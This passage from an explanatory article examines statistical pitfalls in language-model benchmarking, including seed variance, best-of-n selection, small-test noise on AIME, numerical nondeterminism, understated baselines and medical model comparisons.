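The first three gaps in the table may be real even though their second intervals, unlike their first, include zero. The gap between Gemma and Qwen has a seed-level standard error of about 0.67 points, so it is 2.4 standard errors wide. Its second interval includes zero partly because three runs give a poor estimate of σ, so the t-test interval extends three standard errors on each side instead of the usual two. If σ were known to equal the measured values, the interval would run from about −2.9 to −0.3.

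Gemma also trailed both rivals at every seed. On BLEU, another overlap score based on word sequences, its deficits were clear by both intervals. Gemma is probably worse, but three seeds are too few to establish that from chrF++ alone.

The choice of measure also affects the noise. Pant and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the reference answers, which doesn't depend on the text the model generates. On this measure, Llama 3B beat Qwen at every seed, by more than ten times the standard deviation between runs. But the two tied on chrF++, so the more precise measure couldn't be used to tell which model wrote answers closer to the references.

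The reported spread excludes one failed run, a second Qwen run with seed 42. Partway through training, its error on held-out data jumped to 4.8 times its previous best before recovering. The first run with that seed had trained normally. The team acknowledges that it wrote the rule for excluding the failed run after seeing that run's test scores. The standard deviations therefore don't account for the risk that a run fails.

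Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, found a gap that was clear at the question level but disappeared when they retrained their models. They fine-tuned a model to pick which of three statements an image supports. With seed 42, more training data seemed to lower the error rate on 1,000 questions, from 4.9% with 2,000 examples to 3.9% with 2,348 and 3.5% with 2,600. The question-level interval for the first drop, of one point, ran from 0.1 to 2.0 points and so excluded zero.

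Hoque and Hossain then retrained at each training-set size with three new seeds. The average error rates were 3.97%, 4.03% and 4.07%, so the apparent benefit of more data disappeared. The original run on 2,000 examples had turned out badly by chance. Fine-tuning still helped, since the best prompt without it had an error rate of 6.2%.

### Eighteen points on one task, half a point on another version of it

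In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa with five seeds on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of English language tests. The "VAR" row of their main table, which they describe as variance, lists 18.22 for SuperGLUE's version of RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and 12.83 for COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event.

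These figures are standard deviations in percentage points, since the paper's formula for VAR takes a square root and an appendix prints the same figures after ± signs. If they were variances, the standard deviations would be 4.3 and 3.6 points. Accuracy on RTE averaged 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points.

The official test sets have no public answers, so Zhou and colleagues scored the models on development sets of 500 questions for RTE and 100 for COPA. Pairs of COPA checkpoints disagreed on about 32% of questions. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either checkpoint, the gap between two checkpoints' scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.32/100), or 5.7 points, which corresponds to 4 points for a single checkpoint's score. The same calculation for RTE gives less than 2 points. The small number of questions therefore explains only part of the measured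 spread, and most of it must come from some checkpoints being much better than others.

The spread on RTE is probably large because some runs collapsed. The standard deviation of recall, the share of positive cases that a model finds, was 38 points. Three runs at about 84% accuracy and two at about 47%, close to guessing, would give the reported average and spread of 69.6 ± 18.2, even though no run would have scored near 69.6%.

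GLUE also contains a version of RTE, with almost the same number of training examples. On that version, the average was 84.0% and the standard deviation was only 0.47 points, little more than one of the 277 questions. The two versions used different training settings, including a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) twice as high for SuperGLUE. The seed effect can therefore differ greatly between two nearly identical tasks.

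Zhou and colleagues found only a weak correlation, −0.25, between training-set size and the spread of scores across seeds. The steadiest task, QQP, had 364,000 training examples and a standard deviation of 0.07 points. But the standard deviation was 12.2 points for MultiRC, which had 27,000 examples, and only 1.1 for CB, which had 250.

### The best of many runs

Researchers saw this problem early in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning runs fell into successful and failed clusters, covered 2,100 runs. Only the seeds changed between runs. They set the starting values of a new output layer, which held 0.0006% of the model's weights. The standard deviation across runs was 6.9 points on RTE but 0.28 points on a sentiment task with 67,000 training examples.

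Dodge and colleagues also looked at the best run for each task. On RTE, the best BERT run scored 77.3%, while two earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. On a paraphrase task, the best BERT run scored 91.4, beating the published results of three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which ranged from 89.2 to 90.9. BERT scored higher because the team picked the best of 625 runs using the same questions on which it reported the score, not because the model had improved. The team did this deliberately to show how misleading such comparisons can be.

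The size of this advantage follows from simple probability. Suppose n runs of one recipe have scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best run lies above the mean by

σ × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here x is a score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at that distance. Φ(x) is the chance that another run scores lower, so Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all n − 1 other runs do. The factor n appears because any of the n runs could be the best. The result is 1.16σ for five runs, 1.54σ for ten and 2.51σ for a hundred.

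Suppose a team trains its new recipe five times and reports the best run against a single baseline run. If the recipes are equally good and σ is one point, the new recipe will score 1.16 points higher on average. It will score higher five times in six, because the baseline scores higher only when its run is the best of all six.

Data from older kinds of model fit this pattern. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports how much keeping only the best seed inflates scores for random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees. Over nearly 2,000 datasets, the inflation was 0.012 with five seeds, 0.016 with ten and 0.026 with a hundred, on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. The inflation grows in almost exactly the proportions that the formula predicts. Logistic regression, which gives the same result whatever the seed, had no inflation.

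Sorting a leaderboard by score also selects favourable noise along with ability, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out. This happens even if each team submits only one model. Hoque and Hossain's competition entry had a test error rate of 3.5%, the lowest of the team's ten submissions. Three new runs of the same recipe averaged 4.07%.

Some of a selected checkpoint's lead may be real. If training differences add variance τ² to the scores and each checkpoint's luck with the questions adds s², the checkpoint should keep a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of its lead on new questions. If the two variances are equal, the 1.16-point lead would fall to about 0.58 points. Someone who downloads that checkpoint gets the remaining lead, but should not expect any of it from rerunning the recipe.

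Bethard (2022) argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* that developers should tune the seed like any other setting when comparing the best models that two architectures can produce. When they are comparing the whole families of models, Bethard argues that changing only the seed gives a small and biased sample, because the models in a family also differ in their other training settings. Tuning the seed is fair only if both sides get the same number of attempts and choose their winners on separate validation questions.

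Dodge and colleagues compare searches of unequal size by plotting the expected best score against the number of runs. On all four of their tasks, the curve was still rising at the largest number of runs they tried. These curves are estimates, and in simulations, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) found that an estimator with a downward bias had a smaller overall error than the unbiased one.

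## Mathematical reasoning models ranked on a 30-question exam

A score can also change without any retraining, because the same checkpoint samples new answers on each run. The change tends to be largest on short tests. In early 2025, many teams ranked mathematical reasoning models on AIME'24, the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

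Much of this work started from R1-Distill, a family of small models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces from its much larger R1 model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) used reinforcement learning to further train the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training took at most a day on four GPUs and cost about $42. Their three checkpoints, Open-RS1, Open-RS2 and Open-RS3, scored 30.0%, 30.0% and 46.7% on AIME'24, compared with 28.8% for the base model. They reported that Open-RS3 surpassed OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, which they listed at 44.6%.

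The three new scores count first attempts, so they correspond to 9, 9 and 14 correct answers. The lead over o1-preview is 2.1 points, less than one question. Dang and Ngo took the base model's score, 28.8%, from earlier papers. That isn't a whole number of questions out of 30, so it must be an average over repeated attempts. They therefore compared one attempt by each new model with an average that another team had measured.

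These small models from 2025 are useful for studying evaluation methods because one group tested many of them in the same way and published how much the scores varied. The scores don't indicate what AI can now do in mathematics.

### The same models tested ten times

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated 33 models with a common procedure. They rented single-GPU machines with the same type of GPU, used the same evaluation software, and tuned the sampling settings for each model. They used ten evaluation seeds each for AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23 (a set of 40 easier competition problems), and three seeds each for three larger sets. The table gives average scores for the 1.5-billion-weight base model and seven models fine-tuned from it, with the standard deviation across runs after the ± sign.

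| Model | AIME'24 | AMC'23 | AIME'25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (base) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 52.4 ± 0.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 75.0 ± 3.3 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 53.2 ± 1.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 73.0 ± 5.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 | 53.7 ± 0.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 69.2 ± 5.5 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 | 51.8 ± 0.8 |
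| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 72.5 ± 5.4 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 53.9 ± 1.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 79.5 ± 5.1 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 54.9 ± 0.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 78.8 ± 4.1 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 56.5 ± 0.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 76.2 ± 4.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 55.5 ± 1.1 |

Open-RS3 averaged 29.7% on AIME'24, one point above the base model and 17 points below its published score. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, so a lucky attempt is unlikely to explain the whole drop, and differences in hardware or settings may have contributed. On AMC'23, the choice of checkpoint probably contributed to the drop, because the published scores match the highest values that Dang and Ngo describe for each training run. The best of these scores, 80.0% for Open-RS2, fell to an average of 73.0%.

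Other studies found similar variation between evaluation seeds. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), one checkpoint answered each AIME'24 question 128 times, giving 16 sets of eight answers per question. The average score was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between sets. Averaging eight answers divides the spread of single runs by √8, so single runs would vary by about 5.7 points. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, the spread with 32 answers per question was 0.7 to 1.2 points, which implies 4.0 to 6.8 points for single runs.

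Newer small models vary in the same way. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B scored between 42.9% and 47.5% on AIME'24 across three evaluation seeds, even with eight answers per question. On another 30-question competition set, its scores ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%. Its average over four such sets varied by only 1.3 points.

### Two gaps over ten runs

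Open-RS2 averaged 2.6 points more than its base model on AIME'24, and DeepScaleR averaged 8.3 points more. The ± figures in the table describe how far a single run tends to land from the average. They don't shrink as the tester adds runs, because an eleventh run would be as variable as the first ten. The average varies less than a single run does, since high and low scores partly cancel. The standard error of the average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across runs and n is the number of runs. For the base model this is 4.8/√10, or 1.5 points.

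The standard error of a gap combines the standard errors of both averages, as in the Turkish comparison. For Open-RS2 it is √(7.7²/10 + 4.8²/10), or 2.9 points. The 2.6-point gap is smaller than its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to +8.7. For DeepScaleR the standard error is √(6.6²/10 + 4.8²/10), or 2.6 points. The 8.3-point gap is more than three times its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.8 to 13.8.

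A reader who compared the single-run ranges could miss this difference. One standard deviation around the average covers 23.9% to 33.5% for the base model and 30.4% to 43.6% for DeepScaleR. Because these ranges overlap, one run of the base model could plausibly beat one run of DeepScaleR, but the overlap doesn't show whether the averages differ. With a thousand runs, the ranges would overlap just as much, while the standard error of the gap between the averages would fall to about a quarter of a point.

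*TGRL* (2026) makes the opposite mistake and treats weak evidence as strong. It compares two training methods over five seeds and counts gaps wider than the individual standard deviations as statistical evidence. With five runs per model, a gap of one standard deviation is only 1.6 standard errors, and significance requires 2.3. The paper's method leads by 3.0 to 6.9 points on the AIME exams, and those leads may well be real, but this rule can't establish that.

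The standard deviations are also estimates. The three Open-RS models score about the same on AIME'24, yet their standard deviations range from 4.6 to 7.7 points. Estimates from ten runs could easily differ that much by chance. If the true standard deviation for Open-RS2 were 5.5 points, its gap would still be only 1.1 standard errors. Results for individual questions would give a much better estimate. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, a variance estimate based on individual questions was about 500 times less variable than one based on the five total scores.

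Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only model in this group with robust gains across benchmarks. They say that FastCuRL's gains did not carry over significantly to AIME'25, which they interpret as overfitting to existing tests. In the table, however, FastCuRL leads the base model by 7.6 points on AIME'24 (3.7 standard errors) and by 4.7 points on AIME'25 (2.3 standard errors). DeepScaleR leads FastCuRL by 3.3 points on AIME'25, with a standard error of 1.8, so these runs don't show that one model generalises better than the other.

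STILL-3's 6.0-point lead over its base model on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors, which would count as significant in a single planned comparison. But Hochlehnert and colleagues compared nine fine-tuned models with that base model. Even if none had improved, the chance of at least one lead or deficit that large could be as high as 16%. STILL-3's leads on AIME'25 and AMC'23 were less than two points, so its AIME'24 result is weak evidence of a general gain.

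### What ten runs cannot remove

All ten runs used the same 30 questions, so the calculations above leave out the variation due to the choice of questions. For a single run of the base model, the formula for one score gives a standard error of √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points. Answer sampling accounts for 4.8 points, which leaves √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points, for the choice of questions.

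Averaging ten runs reduces the part of the standard error due to variation in the model's answers from 4.8 to 1.5 points, but the 6.7 points due to the choice of questions stay the same. The standard error for new questions of the same kind therefore falls only from 8.3 to √(6.7² + 1.5²), or about 7 points, and more runs could not bring it below 6.7.

Pairing reduces this error for a gap between two models. The size of the reduction depends on the correlation between their success rates on individual questions, which can't be calculated from their averages. If the correlation were 0.9, DeepScaleR's 8.3-point gap would have a standard error of about 3.9 points for new questions and would still be significant. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 4.8 points and the gap would no longer be significant.

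AIME'25 provides more direct evidence because it has 30 different questions from the same competition. DeepScaleR beat its base model there by 8.0 points. The first-attempt gain is 4.4 points in another table from the same study, which compares success over several attempts. The two figures differ considerably, but both are gains. DeepScaleR also gained about three points on each of MATH500 (500 questions) and OlympiadBench (675 questions).

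Each recipe had only one checkpoint, so these runs can't show how a retrained model would score. Retraining could change scores by as much as the gaps between the models. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) reports a spread across five training seeds on AIME'24 and AMC'23 that is about as large as its gains.

### Hardware, software and rounding

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on different computer clusters, keeping the seeds and sampling settings fixed. Scores on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between clusters, even when averaged over several seeds. That is almost as large as DeepScaleR's gain. A team that tests its own model on one cluster and copies its rival's score from a paper could report such a difference as progress.

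They also compared two evaluation packages, LightEval and Evalchemy, with three seeds per model. The base model scored 26.6% on AIME'24 with both. Another model, s1.1-7B, scored 22.2% with LightEval and 17.7% with Evalchemy. Either the software or chance may have caused this 4.5-point difference. In the main results, s1.1-7B had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 2.6 points.

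Other settings have clearer effects. A low limit on output length lowers scores because it cuts off long reasoning before the model reaches an answer. Leaving out the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's question, also lowers scores for models trained with one.

Part of the hardware effect comes from rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) compares levels of numerical precision. Most testers run models in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders can give different totals in BF16, but gives the same total in FP32, a 32-bit format.

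Such differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one example, the two most likely next tokens were "know" and "have". One run gave them probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". Another run gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so it chose "have", and the two answers diverged after that.

The 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill, using greedy decoding in BF16, had a standard deviation of 9 points in its AIME'24 accuracy across hardware configurations. Its answers to all 30 questions diverged between configurations, after an average of 46 tokens. In FP32, no answers diverged, so the standard deviation was zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points for the same model with random sampling, so greedy decoding in BF16 was no steadier.

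Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling on six configurations. In BF16, the standard deviation between configurations was 1.7 points for this model's average over 16 runs and 0.4 points for its average over 64. New evaluation seeds would produce about as much variation, since a standard deviation of 6.3 points for single runs falls to 1.6 for averages over 16 runs and 0.8 over 64. Rounding appears to act much like a change of seed, and averaging reduces its effect in the same way. If so, rounding alone probably doesn't explain 8-point differences between averages on different clusters. Differences in software, or too few runs in each average, could also have contributed.

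Exact repeatability takes extra memory or running time. FP32 doubles both compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes two other approaches. One makes results independent of batch size on a given type of GPU but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. The other, called ReproFuse, gives identical results on different types of GPU.

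These methods help other people reproduce a score, but they don't make it more representative. A greedy run in FP32 gives the same 30 answers every time, but repeating it can't show whether the score was lucky.

### Understated scores for the starting model

A fine-tuned model can also appear to improve because the comparison understates its base model's score. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) published results for DeepScaleR that can be compared with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues.

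| Benchmark | Base model, published | Base model, re-evaluated | DeepScaleR, published | DeepScaleR, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| AMC'23 | 62.9 | 71.5 | 73.6 | 76.2 |
| MATH500 | 82.8 | 84.9 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.3 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 55.5 |

DeepScaleR's gain shrank by roughly half on all four tests. On AIME'24 it fell from 14.3 to 8.3 points because DeepScaleR scored lower. On the other three tests DeepScaleR scored the same or higher, but the base model's score rose by more. On OlympiadBench, for example, the gain fell from 6.7 to 3.1 points.

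Dang and Ngo used the same published scores for the base model. Their Open-RS1 scored 52.4% on OlympiadBench, apparently nine points above the base model's 43.3%. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested both models, Open-RS1 scored 53.2%, close to its published result, but the base model scored 52.4%. More runs of Open-RS1 alone would not have exposed the discrepancy in the base model's scores, because Open-RS1's score was accurate.

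In a 2025 critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with scores from the model's developer or from the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. (Prabhu worked on both projects.) They found that most of the papers reported a starting score too low to show how much the training had helped. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model had in the developer's tests or the re-evaluation.

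One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), found that rewarding Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards raised the score from about 49% to about 70%. But Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model before training, which would reduce the gain to about six points.

That subtraction mixes two test set-ups. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without rerunning the trained models, whose scores might also have risen under a better set-up. They acknowledge that some of the developer's scores came from prompts with worked examples, while the papers' prompts had none. The trained models may still have improved, but the comparison shows that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

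Chandak and colleagues suspect that some of the training mainly taught models to work with the test's format. Better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings might then produce the same gain without changing any weights. A team can check this by testing both the starting model and the trained model, giving the starting model the settings that suit it best.

### The gains that held up

Some improvements were too large for any of these problems to explain easily. A reinforcement learning recipe called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500 and from 29.0% to 43.8% on OlympiadBench. The model had not been trained to follow instructions beforehand. Even if the original and trained models had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the MATH500 gap would be about 2.8 points, so the 15.1-point gain is more than five standard errors.

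These gains did not always extend to the newest exam. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME'24 but only 0.1 on AIME'25, and another recipe, LIMR, gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 but lost 0.9 on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as further evidence of overfitting. They may be right, but AIME'25 may also have been too hard to show an improvement, since all three models scored below 9% on it, or fewer than three questions out of 30.

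DeepScaleR shows that reinforcement learning can also improve a model that already reasons well. It was trained far more extensively than the Open-RS models, at a cost Dang and Ngo estimate at about $3,629, compared with $42 for theirs. The comparison includes only one checkpoint of each model, and their training data differed, so it can't show how much of the difference in scores came from the extra training.

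Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers, produced larger gains. OpenThinker is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on reasoning traces written by a stronger model. This training raised its AIME'24 score from 12.3% to 30.5% and its AIME'25 score from 7.3% to 26.0%, and added 11 points on MATH500 and 17 on OlympiadBench. The AIME'24 gain is about eight standard errors, counting only the variation between runs. The similar gain on AIME'25 makes it unlikely that the improvement came from a lucky set of questions.

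This doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is the better method. OpenThinker started from a model with little training in long reasoning, so it had more room to improve. DeepScaleR and the Open-RS models started from R1-Distill, which had already learned from R1's reasoning traces.

A later version, OpenThinker2, averaged 53.0% on AIME'24, against 52.3% for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill. That 0.7-point lead has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is too small to show which model is better. On the 675-question OlympiadBench, OpenThinker2 scored 46.9% and R1-Distill scored 67.3%.

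## Medical models compared with the general models they came from

In several of the mathematics comparisons, a low published score for the base model made later training look more useful than it was. The same concern applies to medical models. Developers usually make these by training a general model further on medical text, much of it from PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers, and then report higher scores on medical exam questions.

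Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, checked how much of that gain comes from the medical training. They tested ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and two medical vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They describe 22 sets of text questions and eight sets of image questions. (Their tables list 21 text sets. Thirteen test medical knowledge, and eight ask about clinical notes, the records that doctors write about patients.)

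### Three controls

Each medical model was compared with the general model it was built from. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and size, so they differ only in medical training. Six of the nine publications that introduced these medical models had made this comparison, but none had tested whether the gap was statistically significant.

The team also chose a prompt for each model separately. For every question set, it drew ten prompt formats at random, which differed in details such as punctuation and capital letters, and added a default format. For tests with three worked examples in the prompt, it also drew ten sets of examples, which gave 11 × 10 = 110 combinations. Each model used the combination it scored best with on up to 500 separate validation questions. If a medical model's developers had published a full format, the team kept it and varied only the examples.

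The third control was a paired bootstrap, the resampling method behind the question-level intervals for the Nepali models. For a test of n questions, it works as follows:

1. Give each question a difference of +1 if only the medical model is right, −1 if only the base model is right, and 0 otherwise.
2. Draw n questions at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
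3. Average the differences for the questions drawn. This is the accuracy gap on one imitation test.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 gaps. Sort them and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The middle 95% that remain span the 95% confidence interval.

Each bootstrap draw keeps the two models' answers to a question together, as the paired standard error does. For models A and B from the first section, which disagreed on 24 of 200 questions, the bootstrap would give an interval of about −3 to +7 points, almost the same as the formula gave.

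Jeong and colleagues counted a win for the medical model if the whole interval lay above zero, a loss if it lay below zero, and a tie if it included zero.

### Few wins and many ties

The table gives the results with all three controls in place. The team left out pairs in which the medical model had trained on the question set, so only seven language models appear in the medical knowledge rows.

| Question sets | Comparisons | Won | Tied | Lost |
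|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 89 | 8 (9.0%) | 50 (56.2%) | 31 (34.8%) |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 89 | 11 (12.4%) | 44 (49.4%) | 34 (38.2%) |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 75 | 21 (28.0%) | 27 (36.0%) | 27 (36.0%) |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 30 | 8 (26.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 17 (56.7%) |
| Images, no examples | 16 | 1 (6.3%) | 12 (75.0%) | 3 (18.8%) |
| Images, three examples | 16 | 1 (6.3%) | 13 (81.3%) | 2 (12.5%) |

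The losses in the first row partly reflect how the models gave their answers. The models wrote free text, and the scoring rule marked an answer wrong if it matched more than one option. The team also ran the tests with each model allowed to answer only with an option's letter. With no examples in the prompt, the medical models then won 15 of the 89 knowledge comparisons, tied 61 and lost 13. One model, BioMedGPT-LM-7B, went from 11 losses to one. On this evidence, most of the medical models had about as much medical knowledge as their base models but were worse at giving answers in the required form.

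Med42-v1-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B did much better than the other medical models on clinical notes. Without examples, the medical models won 21 comparisons, and these two accounted for 13 of those wins and had no losses. Their largest gains, around 20 points or more, came on four sets of questions about whether a patient has a condition such as asthma or diabetes. With about 350 questions in each set, a 20-point gap is at least five standard errors, even without pairing.

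Jeong and colleagues warn that these gains may be overstated, because the base model, Llama-2-70B, was not trained to follow instructions and may have given badly formed answers. But both medical models still beat it on seven of the eight sets when the software allowed only answer letters, so badly formed answers can't fully explain the gains. The gains are probably real, although they may come as much from the conversations in the two models' training data as from the medical content.

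### A prompt that suits one model

Jeong and colleagues then compared the same models without two of the controls. They gave both models the prompt that suited the medical model and counted any lead, however small, as a win. On medical knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% (8 wins) to 74.2% (66 wins). It rose from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes and from 6.3% to 62.5% on images.

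To separate the two causes, the team ran the comparison with separate and with shared prompts, each with and without the statistical test. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, gives results for individual models with a shared prompt and the statistical test. Converting these results to counts shows the effect of the prompt alone.

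| Medical knowledge questions | Separate prompts | Medical model's prompt for both |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, six models (78 comparisons) | 5 wins, 30 losses | 29 wins, 11 losses |
| Three examples, seven models (89 comparisons) | 11 wins, 34 losses | 21 wins, 11 losses |

With no examples included, the shared prompt raised these six models' win rate from 6% to 37%. This accounts for a little under half of the full rise to 74.2%, and dropping the statistical test accounts for most of the rest. All 29 wins passed the bootstrap test, because it measures only the chance variation from which questions were chosen and can't detect a prompt that favours one side.

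Small differences between prompts can change which model wins, as Clinical-Camel's results show. With three examples and a separate prompt for each model, Clinical-Camel won none of its 11 knowledge comparisons with its base model and lost four. When the base model had to use Clinical-Camel's prompt, Clinical-Camel won six and lost none. In one of these comparisons, the two prompts had identical instructions and question wording. Apart from the worked examples, the main difference was that one prompt put asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while the other used hash marks and a colon.

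Choosing prompts separately for each model is fairer, but the choice can be noisy. For nine of the 13 knowledge sets, the team had only 11 to 33 validation questions to rank up to 110 combinations, and for five of the image sets it had only five questions. Many combinations must have tied or won by luck. The bootstrap keeps the chosen prompts fixed, so its intervals leave out this variation.

Results for BioMistral-7B suggest that noise from the choice of prompt affected the comparison. It was the only medical model with more wins than losses on medical knowledge both with and without examples. With three examples and a prompt chosen separately for each model, it beat its base model on six of 13 sets. When the base model used BioMistral's prompt, the two tied on all 13. BioMistral's answers were the same in both cases, so the base model must have scored higher with BioMistral's prompt than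 with its own.

### Ties on tests of 25 questions

Comparing raw scores without a statistical test turns almost every tie into a win or a loss. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel and OpenBioLLM-8B each tied statistically with their base models on more than 60% of the knowledge sets. Both had more losses than wins with or without the test, but raw scores made their medical training look more harmful than the evidence justified.

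For LLaVA-Med, a vision-language model, raw scores had the opposite effect. With the test and three examples, it won on one of eight image sets, tied on five and lost on two, a win rate of 12.5%. Without the test, four of the ties became wins and one became a loss, which raised the win rate to 62.5%. If a coin toss decided each tie, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur 37.5% of the time.

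Five of the eight image sets are subject tests, such as pharmacy and public health, with 25 questions each, so one question is worth four points. If two equally good models disagreed on ten of the 25 questions, the gap between them would have a standard error of 12.6 points, and a lead would have to be about 25 points to count as a win.

The bootstrap can also be too lenient on tests this small. Suppose the models disagree on only four questions and the medical model is right on all four. A resample leaves out all four with probability (21/25)²⁵, or 1.3%. Since this is below 2.5%, the interval excludes zero and the result counts as a win. The same 4 to 0 split is not significant by the exact McNemar test.

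When prompted without examples, the other vision-language model, Med-Flamingo, generally scored well above its base model on the five subject tests, yet it had no wins on any image set. Pooling the five subjects would give 125 questions and reduce the standard error from 12.6 to 5.7 points if the models disagreed at the same rate, which might have shown a gain that the separate tests could not.

### A small gain after further fine-tuning

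Developers often fine-tune a medical model for a specific task, and its earlier training on medical text might make it a better starting point than the general model. To test this, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions from each question set, using adapters for the language models. For each language model and question set, they tried 15 combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

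On medical knowledge, the medical models now scored 1.6 points higher on average than their base models. They won 14 of 26 comparisons, tied 12 and lost none. If the models were equally good, random differences would produce losses about as often as wins, so 14 wins without a loss is strong evidence of a real gain, even though the comparisons share questions and some base models. Each selected setting was trained only once, but variation between training runs would have favored the base models about half the time.

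The rise in wins does not measure how much the extra fine-tuning helped, because the tests also changed. The nine smallest knowledge sets, with 100 to 310 test questions each, were excluded because they lacked training data. The remaining four have 500 to 4,183 questions each, so they can detect smaller gaps.

The gain did not extend to clinical notes, where the medical models won five of 75 comparisons, tied 68 and lost two. Fine-tuning had brought both models in each pair to high scores, which left less room for a difference. On images, the medical models won one comparison, tied four and lost one. Med-Flamingo had the one win, by 3.5 points, on a pathology set with 3,391 questions.

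### What the ties leave open

Many of the ties in the first set of results could hide gains of this size. Suppose a medical model is truly 1.6 points better than its base model and the two disagree on 20% of questions. On a 100-question test, the gap has a standard error of 4.5 points, so the medical model would register a win only about one time in 18. It would need a true lead of about 12.5 points to have an 80% chance of a win on that test, compared with about 1.9 points on the largest set, which has 4,183 questions.

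Most of these tests were too small to support a claim of a one- or two-point gain, so the ties can't show that medical training adds nothing. Some of the wins and losses may also be false, because Jeong and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. Among 89 equally matched pairs, about two wins and two losses would appear by chance.

The base models date from 2023 and 2024, and the results may depend on how much medicine a base model already knows. After further fine-tuning, medical models made from Llama 3 won 3 of 8 knowledge comparisons, while those made from older base models won 11 of 18. Jeong and colleagues note this pattern. Newer general models may have already learned much of the same medical text, which could explain the difference, but the counts are too small to establish a trend.

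### Clinical tasks beyond exam questions

Multiple-choice questions test only part of what a hospital might want from a model. In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) compared 12 medical models with general ones on six clinical tasks, including summarising patients' questions, extracting information from long records and assigning diagnosis codes. They report that 11 of the 12 medical models did worse than the general models they came from.

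The count doesn't separate small drops, which could be due to chance, from large ones. The study also reports no significance tests, and its prompts were not optimized for each model.

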